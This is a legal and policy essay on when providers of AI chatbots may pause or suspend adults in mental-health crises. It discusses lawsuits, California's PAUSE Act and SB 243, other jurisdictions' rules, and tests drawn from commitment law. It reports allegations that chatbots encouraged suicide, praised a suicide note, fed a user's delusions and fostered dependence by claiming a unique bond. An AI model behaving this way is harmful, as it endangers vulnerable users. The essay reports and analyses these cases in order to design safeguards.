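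Stronger enforcement might require a company to check identity documents or track devices for everyone who signs up, so that it can reliably recognise a returning user. That may be justified to stop a planned shooting, but it is much harder to justify as a way to protect one adult from himself, particularly as he could go to a competitor that doesn't check.

The British Columbia government, survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. By September 2026, the company had filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 3 December, California federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the chat logs of the shooter, Van Rootselaar, be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. *U.S. judge orders release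 of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried to keep the logs secret, partly by citing a US law that protects electronic communications. The judge ruled that the company had not shown that this law applied to ChatGPT.

The public has a strong interest in what a chatbot told a mass shooter, but in both this case and *Doe*, a user's private conversations reached people the user had not chosen to tell. Someone who reads about these cases might decide not to tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, much as therapy clients hide them for fear of being hospitalized.

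### Lawsuits over conversations that nobody stopped

In lawsuits over suicides, plaintiffs usually complain that a provider did too little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026) lists about a dozen cases. In one, a 23-year-old Texan talked to ChatGPT for four hours before he died in July 2025. According to the allegations, he said plainly what he was going to do, and the chatbot encouraged him and praised his suicide note. The next month, a 26-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT that his preparations were complete, but nobody alerted the authorities and he died.

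More cases followed in 2026. A Californian with bipolar disorder is suing on his own behalf. He alleges that ChatGPT had too few safeguards, drew him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports a similar case brought by a Canadian mother over her daughter's death.

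The plaintiffs in these lawsuits complain both that the chatbot said terrible things and that nobody stepped in. Ending the Texan's conversation would have stopped the encouragement, but a chatbot that didn't encourage him would have avoided it too. His case is therefore strong evidence against letting that version of ChatGPT keep replying, but only weak evidence that a well-behaved chatbot should have stopped.

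No single case can show how often providers fail to interrupt a dangerous conversation or how often an interruption does harm. Lawyers hear from families after a death, but not from users who had a similar conversation and felt better the next morning, or whom a chatbot helped keep alive. If a user dies a week after losing his account, his family may never connect the two events. The lawsuits would therefore make failures to interrupt look more common than harmful interruptions even if the opposite were true.

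Warnings are also much easier to spot once the outcome is known. The Florida man described immediate preparations in his last messages, so a reviewer who saw them at the time would have had good reason to act. But many users write something vaguer, and a reviewer can't learn which of them to worry about by reading only the logs of users who died. Someone would have to compare those logs with the logs of people who wrote similar things and lived.

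A death after a conversation also doesn't prove that the conversation caused it. Robert Tauler, a lawyer not involved in *Doe*, called the causal link in that case "very attenuated" in the Daily Journal article *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*. The link may be stronger where a chatbot explicitly encouraged a suicide, but a court would still have to ask what the person would have done without it.

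### The PAUSE Act

In February 2026, the Californian legislator Gail Pellerin introduced AB 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act. Its sponsor is Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in April applies to companion chatbots, defined as systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. It exempts customer service bots and most voice assistants and video game characters. The committee thinks general chatbots like ChatGPT can also count as companion chatbots.

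AB 1988 applies when a user makes a "credible crisis expression", a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. The provider must judge this from the context and may not rely on keywords alone, so a novelist's dialogue shouldn't count if the software recognises it as fiction. The threshold is far lower than in commitment law, because a desire is enough and the provider doesn't have to consider how likely or how soon the harm is. The man who twice writes that he wants to die would probably meet it both times. The bill treats suicide and violence the same way, as Senator Kelly's bill does.

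After the first such statement, the chatbot must immediately warn the user that it has detected a crisis expression and that a second one within 72 hours will stop the conversation. It must also acknowledge his distress without judging him, encourage him to seek human support and show the contact details of the 988 crisis line. The warning is fair because he learns the rule before it affects him, but he also learns that he can avoid the pause by not mentioning suicide again for three days.

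A second statement within 72 hours immediately pauses the chatbot's replies. The user sees another supportive message explaining that the pause is meant to interrupt his rumination and will last until a human moderator has reviewed the chat. Requiring two statements should reduce false alarms, but perhaps not by much, because software that mistakes a novelist's first suicidal scene for a confession may well make the same mistake with the next one.

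The bill requires a moderator to read the statements in context, decide what to do under the company's published policy, and record the basis for the decision before the pause can end. The moderator could resume the conversation, suspend or cancel the account, or notify a contact or the authorities. The bill doesn't define when any of these actions is justified, so a company could adopt a policy of canceling every paused account and still comply.

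While the pause lasts, the company may not call it a punishment, a violation or an enforcement action, or give the user a diagnosis, a label or an assessment of his risk. This could spare him some shame. It would also have prevented the confusion OpenAI's rules create by listing "self-harm" among the reasons for closing accounts. But if the moderator cancels his account because she thinks he is in great danger, the company can hardly tell him so during the pause. She must write down her reasons, but the bill doesn't give him a right to see them.

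The bill sets no deadline for the review and gives the user no appeal. Someone who triggers a pause late on a Friday could wait until Monday without the company breaking any explicit rule. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) recommended that the board, which licenses therapists in the state, support the bill. But the board's staff asked Pellerin's office whether she would add a time limit, what training moderators would need, and what evidence supported choosing 72 hours.

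The original version worked quite differently:

| | First draft, February 2026 | Amended bill, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| After the first crisis statement | Supportive message, crisis line, and notice that a pause may follow | The same, with an explicit warning about the 72-hour rule |
| What triggers the pause | The user repeats or escalates the statement | A second statement within 72 hours |
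| How long it lasts | 20 minutes | Until a human moderator has decided |
| Who reads the conversation | Nobody | A moderator, who records the basis for the decision |
| Deadline for review | Not needed | None |
| Appeal | None | None |

In one version, the pause ends automatically after 20 minutes, so a backlog of reviews can't prolong it, but many crises would last longer. In the other, a person reads what the user wrote, but the user may be alone for hours before that happens. The California Assembly's floor analysis, *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026), described the measure as a suspension of the user's account pending human review, which is more accurate than "pause".

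Reviewers would have many cases to handle. If ten million Californians used covered chatbots in a given week, about 15,000 of them would show signs of suicidal planning, at the rate OpenAI has estimated for ChatGPT. If a third of them triggered the pause, 5,000 people a week would wait for a moderator, not counting false alarms or users who expressed only a wish to die.

CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. It argued that human review would threaten the privacy of people discussing sensitive subjects, that the definition could capture speech by people who are not in crisis, and that mandatory wording would stop companies from adopting better clinical practice. It also warned of expensive lawsuits over vague standards. CCIA's members have an interest in avoiding regulation, but the points about privacy and mandatory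 wording are reasonable. A provider would have to include the required statements even if a study found that another message worked better.

The bill could also face a free-speech challenge because it would stop conversations based on what users said. California could answer that the pause is short, leaves the user free to talk to anyone else, and protects life. The missing deadline weakens the claim that the pause is short.

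The Assembly passed AB 1988 in May 2026. Pellerin cancelled all three Senate committee hearings scheduled for June, the last on 26 June, and the bill was still in committee at the beginning of July. California's two-year session ended on 31 August, and bills that had not passed both houses by then failed. AB 1988 was probably one of them, though legislators can move the text of a stalled bill into another one.

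### Laws already in place

Since January 2026, California's existing law, SB 243, has required companies that run companion chatbot platforms to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to publish its details. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis line if they express suicidal thoughts, but the law doesn't require anyone to stop a conversation. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many referrals they have made. An injured person can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

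SB 243 also requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. In 2026, the Senate passed SB 1119, a bill on children's safety with companion chatbots, by 39 votes to none, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The limits on minors' chatbot time described earlier followed in September.

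**New York.** A law in force since November 2025, covering adults as well as minors, requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Companies must also remind users at the start of a conversation and every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. The woman who spends five hours every evening with her AI companion would see the reminder at least twice, but could carry on. New York defines a companion more narrowly than California does, as software that remembers the user, asks emotional questions unprompted and sustains a personal dialogue. A cable industry group wanted AB 1988 to use this definition, which might have excluded many general chatbots, including ones that suicidal people talk to.

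China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personalities and engage users emotionally. If a user explicitly says he is going to kill himself, the draft would require the company to have an employee take over the conversation and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The company would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The final rules may differ from the draft.

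The Chinese draft would have a person take over the conversation from the chatbot, while California's PAUSE Act would stop the chatbot from replying until a person had read the user's messages. A human takeover addresses the objection that a pause abandons someone in crisis, provided the company has enough trained staff at all hours. Compulsory contact with a relative is more worrying, because a law that requires the company to call a guardian could expose a user to the person he is afraid of. Under OpenAI's Trusted Contact, an adult chooses whether to have a contact at all.

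### Whether liability makes providers cut people off too readily

Suppose two suicidal users die, one in the middle of a conversation and the other an hour after the provider stopped replying. The first user's family can show a jury the chat log. The second user's log ends with a helpline number, and his death is hard to connect to the company. A provider's lawyers would much prefer the second log, even if continuing the conversation would have kept the second user alive.

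A statute can strengthen this preference. Under AB 1988, anyone injured because a provider failed to pause a chatbot could sue on the same terms as under SB 243. But if the provider mistakenly paused a novelist's chatbot for two days, she would struggle to find a rule the provider had broken. A provider that can be punished only for failing to pause will reasonably make more mistaken pauses.

Supporters of liability can reply that the lawsuits are mostly about what chatbots said. The obvious way to avoid such a lawsuit is to build a chatbot that doesn't praise suicide notes, which helps every user without taking away anyone's access. Providers also lose money when they turn customers away, which discourages them from cutting users off. Without the threat of liability, a company would have less reason to spend money on safer replies or human reviewers.

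Negligence law could in principle also make a company liable for a harmful cutoff. If a company encourages someone to confide in its chatbot for months and then cuts him off during a crisis, his family could argue that it acted carelessly. The duty that Massachusetts's highest court set out for universities is a useful comparison, since the court's examples of reasonable steps all left the student enrolled. But such a case would be much harder to prove than one based on a chatbot's cruel or reckless words.

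Providers have reacted differently so far. After families sued, Character.AI ended open-ended chats for all minors, which fits the fear that liability would make providers overreact. OpenAI faces many of the suicide lawsuits, yet it kept ChatGPT talking to adults in distress and added a Trusted Contact feature. Liability evidently doesn't force every provider to withdraw, though it may have influenced which users providers were willing to keep.

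Overreaction is therefore a more convincing worry about a statute that orders a pause on vague grounds than about negligence law in general. A legislature could reduce the problem by protecting providers from liability when they let a user keep talking to a carefully tested model while a trained reviewer checks the case. It could also count both unnecessary pauses and failures to pause when one was needed. AB 1988 would have made companies report how many crisis expressions they detected and how long each pause lasted, but not how many pauses their own moderators thought unnecessary.

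## Applying the legal tests to an AI provider

No published proposal seems to apply commitment law directly to AI accounts. The closest legal proposal, Lior's *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), argues that a duty on AI firms to protect or warn users could make the firms' liability clearer. The title refers to a 1976 California case, which held that a therapist may have to protect someone a patient threatens. Such a duty would define when a company must act, but not when it has gone too far. The tests and safeguards below are therefore inferences from the legal rules, adapted to what a provider can know.

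### Five questions before a suspension

*Is serious harm likely soon?* For a suicidal user, "soon" should mean within hours or days. The evidence should include something more specific than a wish to die, such as a plan, a time or a recent attempt. Asking the user is often the simplest way to find out. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a chatbot ask directly about the risk when it detects signs of a crisis, and respond in proportion.

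The user's answer is still imperfect evidence. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, warns that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people can write similar words in very different states, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. A provider can act more confidently on a stated plan than on its interpretation of a vague remark.

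*Is the user's choice impaired?* A provider can rarely establish this, but for mild measures it may not need to. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule of "minimal inference", under which a system infers only what its response requires. Suspending a user requires more inference than changing a reply, because it overrides his decision to use the service. The provider would need some evidence that this decision is impaired, for example that he is very drunk or can't explain in his own words what he is risking. Without such evidence, the provider can still refuse to give harmful replies, but only hard paternalism would justify suspending him.

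*Does the chatbot contribute to the danger, so that removing it would lower the risk?* The company has a record of every reply, so it can investigate this question more easily than it can assess the user's state of mind. It should look for replies that describe methods, confirm false beliefs or encourage secrecy. Kind replies can also be dangerous. Xu and colleagues describe a chatbot that acknowledges distress so well that the user feels soothed and puts off getting urgent help. Even if the company finds harmful replies, it may be able to stop them without removing the user.

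*Has the provider tried every milder measure or ruled it out?* The provider should have to prove that it has, as the state did in Sergio F.'s case, and should record why each alternative would fail. A mild measure also needs to achieve something. Mental Health Law Online's *Re AA (Social media and internet use)* quotes a 2021 English judgment which ruled that daily checks of a man's electronic devices were not in his best interests, because they produced no useful evidence, gave him no protection and distressed him.

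One test is whether losing access would do more harm than it prevents, which depends partly on the time of day. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used chatbots in a mental health crisis, cites research showing that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m., when friends and professionals are hard to reach. Of the people surveyed, 26% had not wanted to burden another human. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, an opinion article, mentions 30 Replika users who said the app had helped them avoid suicide. Their reports don't prove that it did, but a provider should consider the possibility before it cuts someone off.

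A suspension should pass all five tests, but milder measures need not. People who accept American commitment law might drop the test of impaired choice when death seems close. Those who prefer a law based on capacity would keep that test, but might allow suspension when the harm is less immediate.

### Safeguards in proportion to the loss

A provider can put rough numbers on the *Mathews* factors: the possible loss, the mistakes a safeguard would prevent, and the burden of that safeguard. Suppose a provider restricts 1,000 users and 290 of those restrictions are mistakes, the same error rate as in the earlier example with a human reviewer. Suppose also that a second review takes 20 minutes per case and catches half the mistakes.

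If the restriction is a 30-day suspension, 333 hours of reviewing would save the wrongly suspended users up to 4,350 days without access, or about 13 days for each hour of work. If it is a twenty-minute pause, the same work would save less than 50 hours, and many reviews would finish after the pause had ended. For a very short pause, an automatic end is a better safeguard than review. These figures cover only lost time, and a pause in the middle of a confession may hurt the user far more than would be expected from its length.

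| Measure | Evidence | Who decides | When it ends | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Banner or reminder** | A plausible sign of risk | Software | When the user dismisses it | A way to report a mistake |
| **More careful model or topic limit** | Signs of danger, or harmful replies by the chatbot | Software, with staff checking a sample | After a set period, such as a day | Notice of the change and the reason |
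| **Pause** | A stated plan, and a reason to think the conversation adds to the danger | Software at first; a person within hours if it is still running | At a fixed time, even if nobody has reviewed it | A direct link to human help |
| **Suspension** | Clear and convincing evidence on all five questions | A trained reviewer who has heard from the user | Within two weeks, unless the provider proves its case again | Written reasons, a copy of the data, and an appeal |

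The times in the table are judgments, and other reasonable people might choose different ones. The table omits termination because a danger expected within days can't justify a permanent ban, though grounds other than the user's own safety might justify one.

A notice should tell users what has stopped, why, when it will resume, how to object, and that they haven't broken a rule. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025), a paper on mental health support from chatbots, suggests telling people at the start what kinds of support a chatbot can't give, so that a later limit makes more sense to them.

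*The Agony of Opacity* proposes a complaints process modeled on health insurance. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay can appeal within the company and then ask for an independent outside review. The proposal concerns harmful replies, but the same two stages would suit suspensions. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal, and should consider the user's current condition as well as the messages that led to the suspension.

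A suspended user should be able to download his conversations immediately, because he may need them for work, for his therapist or for his appeal. EU law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. The provider could leave out its chatbot's descriptions of suicide methods. Withholding the conversations in case he uses them to rebuild a harmful companion on another service would be a further restriction, which the provider would have to justify separately.

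His access should return automatically on the stated date. If he wants it back sooner, he should be able to talk to a reviewer and perhaps start with a more careful model. A doctor's letter should not be the only route, since many people can't easily get one.

Providers should also publish how often they use each measure, how long it lasts and how often reviewers reverse it. Outside clinicians could estimate errors by reviewing a random sample of restrictions, including those that nobody appealed, and a sample of conversations the software didn't flag. Australia already has related requirements. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes an enforceable code there that covers chatbots and requires companies to report on their compliance every year and offer a way to complain. Companies can face penalties of up to A$49.9 million.

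### An adult with a plan for tonight

Suppose the man who has twice written that he wants to die now adds that he will kill himself tonight, has what he needs to do it, and has been drinking since six. The possible harm is his death within hours. The drinking is some evidence that his choice is impaired, and probably enough to justify measures that last until morning.

The provider's next step should depend on the chatbot's replies so far. If they have been careful and have urged him to get help, nothing suggests that suspending his access would make him safer. A suspension would therefore fail the legal tests, however serious the danger, and it would leave him alone at the worst time of night.

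The provider should keep the conversation open but change how the chatbot responds. In an acute emergency, Xu and colleagues want the chatbot to put physical safety ahead of rapport, interrupt the flow of the conversation, say plainly that the situation is urgent and explain how to get emergency help. Kaveladze and colleagues want it to keep talking and recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user pushes back. The chatbot could also help him write to his sister.

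The chatbot should be honest about what it can't do. The man needs to know tonight that it can't call emergency services or check on him the next day. In their study of refused referrals, Nepal and colleagues coded whether replies stated specific limits like these.

If a companion character has been praising his plan, the provider should stop the character at once and switch him to a safer model. If the provider has no safer model, a pause is justified, but a trained person should take over the conversation, or the app should at least connect him directly to a crisis line. A reviewer should read the case within an hour. The restriction on him should lapse in the morning unless there is new evidence, but the provider shouldn't bring the character back for anyone until the character has been fixed.

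Reasonable people would disagree about whether the provider should call the police. Some would say that emergency services exist for this situation. Others would say that a police visit is much more intrusive than any limit on an account, and that fear of such visits keeps some people from asking for help. A call seems defensible if he has named a time and refused all other help, and if a trained person has read the conversation. Even then, the provider may not know where he is.

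They would also disagree about a sober man who had reached the same decision over a year. Feinberg might let him decide, but no provider would have to help him carry it out.

### An adult whose delusion is costing her savings

A bookkeeper has spent six weeks in long conversations with a chatbot. She now believes that together they have discovered a way to draw limitless electricity from the ground under her house. She has spent $30,000 of her $50,000 in savings on drilling and plans to pay the contractor another $15,000 on Friday.

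Commitment law mainly covers physical injury, so by that standard she isn't dangerous to herself. But the next payment is days away and she may never get the money back. English capacity law fits her case better because it covers financial decisions. She understands the price but not that the generator can't work, which makes her more like Feinberg's inventor with the iron wings than the scientist who had tested his wings for ten years. The provider can be confident about the physics without diagnosing her.

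The chatbot has clearly contributed if it has been calling the idea a breakthrough. Xu and colleagues explain that a chatbot's apparent authority makes its agreement look like evidence, and that each confirmation makes a belief harder to correct. She may also trust the chatbot more than she trusts her friends. According to a Stanford research summary, most of the people studied who had delusional spirals with chatbots believed the chatbot was sentient and formed a strong relationship with it.

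Long conversations add to the problem. Morrin recalls that Microsoft temporarily limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023, after finding that longer ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone.

The provider could try many things before suspending her access. It could switch her to another model, start a new conversation in which the chatbot has no memory of the generator, and have the chatbot say that its earlier answers were wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest acknowledging the person's experience without building on the belief, and inviting the person to check the facts. The chatbot could urge her to consult an independent engineer before Friday. If she persuades the new model to agree with her, the provider could block conversations about the generator for two weeks and still let her use the chatbot for her work.

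A suspension might convince her that somebody wants to suppress the discovery. Morrin points out that premature or imposed endings in psychotherapy are associated with poorer outcomes, though this doesn't prove that any particular chatbot rule is harmful. Suspending her for a few days would be defensible only if the chatbot kept endorsing the theory, no milder measure could stop it, and she couldn't explain the risk. But if the company can't stop any of its models from doing this, it should fix the models, because other users will have the same problem.

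The notice should say that the chatbot's earlier answers about the generator were wrong, not that she seems delusional. If she contests the topic limit, she should be able to send in test results, and a reviewer who knows some physics may be more useful than a psychiatrist.

Some people would say that she has the right to risk her own savings, and that the company's duty ends once it has corrected its own mistakes. Others would want the company to contact her family, because its product helped cause the loss. OpenAI's Trusted Contact would not help, because it covers only self-harm.

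This would be easier if the bookkeeper had given an instruction in advance. *Delusions by design?* proposes digital advance statements for people with psychotic disorders, but she may have no such history. The paper considers it unclear whether chatbots can cause psychosis in people who weren't already vulnerable. *The Agony of Opacity* proposes inviting everyone who starts using a chatbot for mental health support or philosophical discussion to describe their warning signs and the help they would want. The bookkeeper started using the chatbot to talk about electricity, so she might never have seen the invitation.

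### An adult who spends all day with a companion

A 58-year-old widower talks to an AI companion for ten hours a day. He pays his bills, sleeps normally and mentions his daughter's Sunday visits. He has never written about harming himself.

Nothing suggests that the widower faces serious harm soon or that he can't decide how to spend his time. In *Re AA*, the judge declined to find that the man lacked capacity to use the internet when there had been no evidence for many months that he was putting himself at risk online. The companion may well be the reason the widower stays indoors, but no one has identified a danger that it could contribute to.

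The provider also has several milder options, such as showing him his weekly hours, offering a limit that he sets himself and no longer sending messages that invite him back. Being cut off from the companion could be a serious loss. Fraser and colleagues report that companions often complement human relationships, and that the evidence gives little support to the stereotype that their users are socially deficient. A restriction imposed on him would fail every test.

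The company should still examine its own product. Xu and colleagues regard some dependence as an ordinary part of caring how someone responds. They object when the system amplifies it, for example by claiming a unique bond with the user. A provider can stop the system from making such claims to any user. Xu and colleagues also want the system to notice when a user's social world is shrinking and to intervene gently, since people who are becoming dependent usually feel things are going well. Asking the widower about his daughter's visit would be harmless. Analysing his chats for loneliness every day for years would be more like the useless checks in *Re AA*.

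*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating chatbots as fiduciaries, which would require them to put the user's interests first. In its example of a user who asks for advice on the best vape, the chatbot should consider whether the harm is acute or chronic, how severe and likely it is, and whether it affects other people, but should act as an adviser and not as a moral authority. Any harm in the widower's case is slow, uncertain and mostly to himself, so by this reasoning the chatbot should at most advise him.

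A hard paternalist might still want a daily limit for every user, and the public may have some sympathy with that. Fathom's *The Governance Gap in Companion Chatbots* describes a January 2026 poll in which 76% of Americans supported preventing users from developing an unhealthy emotional bond with AI. But people who support this may disagree about whether the widower's bond is unhealthy.

The answer would change if he wrote that he had stopped seeing his daughter because he couldn't leave the companion, and that he had tried several times to cut down. The provider should then ask what he wants and help him set a limit, but it still wouldn't have grounds to suspend him.

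### Objections to borrowing from commitment law

Restricting a chatbot account doesn't take away bodily liberty, so a provider should face a lower bar than a hospital for mild measures. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* calls a false crisis alarm "largely harmless". In the health app it describes, an alarm notifies a researcher and directs the user to emergency services. A false alarm that led to a month's suspension would do real harm, so the lower bar shouldn't apply to a suspension like that.

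In another respect, the bar should be higher for a provider, because it usually has only text. A psychiatrist can see a patient trembling, smell alcohol and telephone his wife. A provider can ask questions, and it can choose measures that don't depend on a diagnosis, such as correcting a false reply. When a measure does depend on the user's state of mind, weak evidence is a reason not to take it.

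Other critics doubt that rules from medicine suit companies at all. KevinMD's *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) points out that health professionals who report a dangerous patient also have duties to protect privacy, act in the patient's best interest and obtain informed consent, none of which applies to a chatbot. Tech Policy Press' *We need political philosophy for mental health chatbots* argues that frameworks designed for the clinical encounter can't govern products that lack medicine's institutions.

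This is a good argument against giving companies a doctor's powers without a doctor's duties. It is a weaker argument against applying the safeguards in commitment law to them, since those safeguards exist largely because courts did not trust doctors to decide alone. But the safeguards rely on judges who don't work for the hospital. A company that reviews all its own suspensions has no independent judge, so users need an outside body to hear at least the longer ones.

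Users can also switch services, which makes a restriction less burdensome but less useful. Xu and colleagues argue that people denied emotional conversation on regulated platforms don't gain human support but move to role-play communities or to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Total exposure might then rise and become harder to see. It is uncertain how often this happens.

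**Privacy.** A provider can't detect danger without monitoring what people write. Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* warns that safety mandates increasingly conflict with privacy requirements. According to *The Agony of Opacity*, some people who use chatbots for mental health support already disguise details of their lives because they worry about how companies will use the data.

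Xu and colleagues would let each assessment expire when the situation that prompted it ends, so that nobody is permanently labeled. This works well for the man with a plan for tonight but less well for the bookkeeper, whose problem is visible only across six weeks of conversations. A provider could keep brief safety notes for 30 days, let users read and correct them, then delete them. Some users would object, with some justification, that even this is too intrusive.

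Commitment law is contested. *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* describes how American standards narrowed and then widened again. A provider that copied one state's statute would be taking a side in that dispute, so it is more useful to borrow the questions that commitment law addresses than any one state's answers.

### How the published proposals compare

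In October 2026, Xu and colleagues proposed that companies protect people in "vulnerability situations" instead of fixed vulnerable groups. A situation combines the user's condition, the content of the conversation, the direction of the relationship and the design of the product, so the same person can be resilient in one conversation and vulnerable in the next. Their example is a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. Three sets of group rules might apply to them, and a system that always chose the strictest would add restrictions with each misfortune.

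They would still let age or illness raise the level of care, especially for children, but neither would decide by itself what a user may do. Their safeguards include inferring as little as possible about the user, letting assessments expire, giving users a right to contest them, and preferring proportionate, reversible measures. They wrote these safeguards for adjusting a chatbot's replies, so using them to support appeals and automatic end dates for suspensions is an inference, though a fairly natural one. They concede that their framework requires more than current systems can reliably do.

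In March 2026, Kaveladze and colleagues proposed a model based on community helpers, such as teachers and religious leaders, whom organisations train to recognise a crisis, listen and connect people to support. They call it unacceptable for a chatbot to avoid users in crisis to limit its developer's liability. They suggest that governments could shield developers whose products follow agreed guidelines from liability. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot and could benefit from such protection. The idea may still be good, but an independent body should write the guidelines.

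They also point out a problem with switching to a safer model. If a chatbot has spent months playing a zany alien friend, a sudden change to a serious helper will be jarring, but staying in character during a suicidal crisis could be just as bad. They want designers to work this out with users, clinicians and people who have been through a crisis.

In a paper that appeared in April 2026, Fraser and colleagues want providers to introduce restrictions on access gradually and with adequate notice, though they mainly discuss children who rely on a chatbot. In an emergency, they see promise in moving a user from a harmful relationship with a chatbot to something safer, such as another model, a parent or the emergency services.

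Their main proposal is a general duty of care that would require companies to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. They don't want companies to satisfy it by completing a checklist. That concern is fair for any list of tests, because a provider could fill in a form with five good answers about the bookkeeper and still have treated her badly.

None of these three proposals specifies how certain a provider must be before it suspends an adult's account, who must prove the danger, or when the provider must restore access. The answers suggested here come from commitment law. A general duty of care could cover harms that nobody has thought to list, but a user who is locked out couldn't use it to work out when his access will return.
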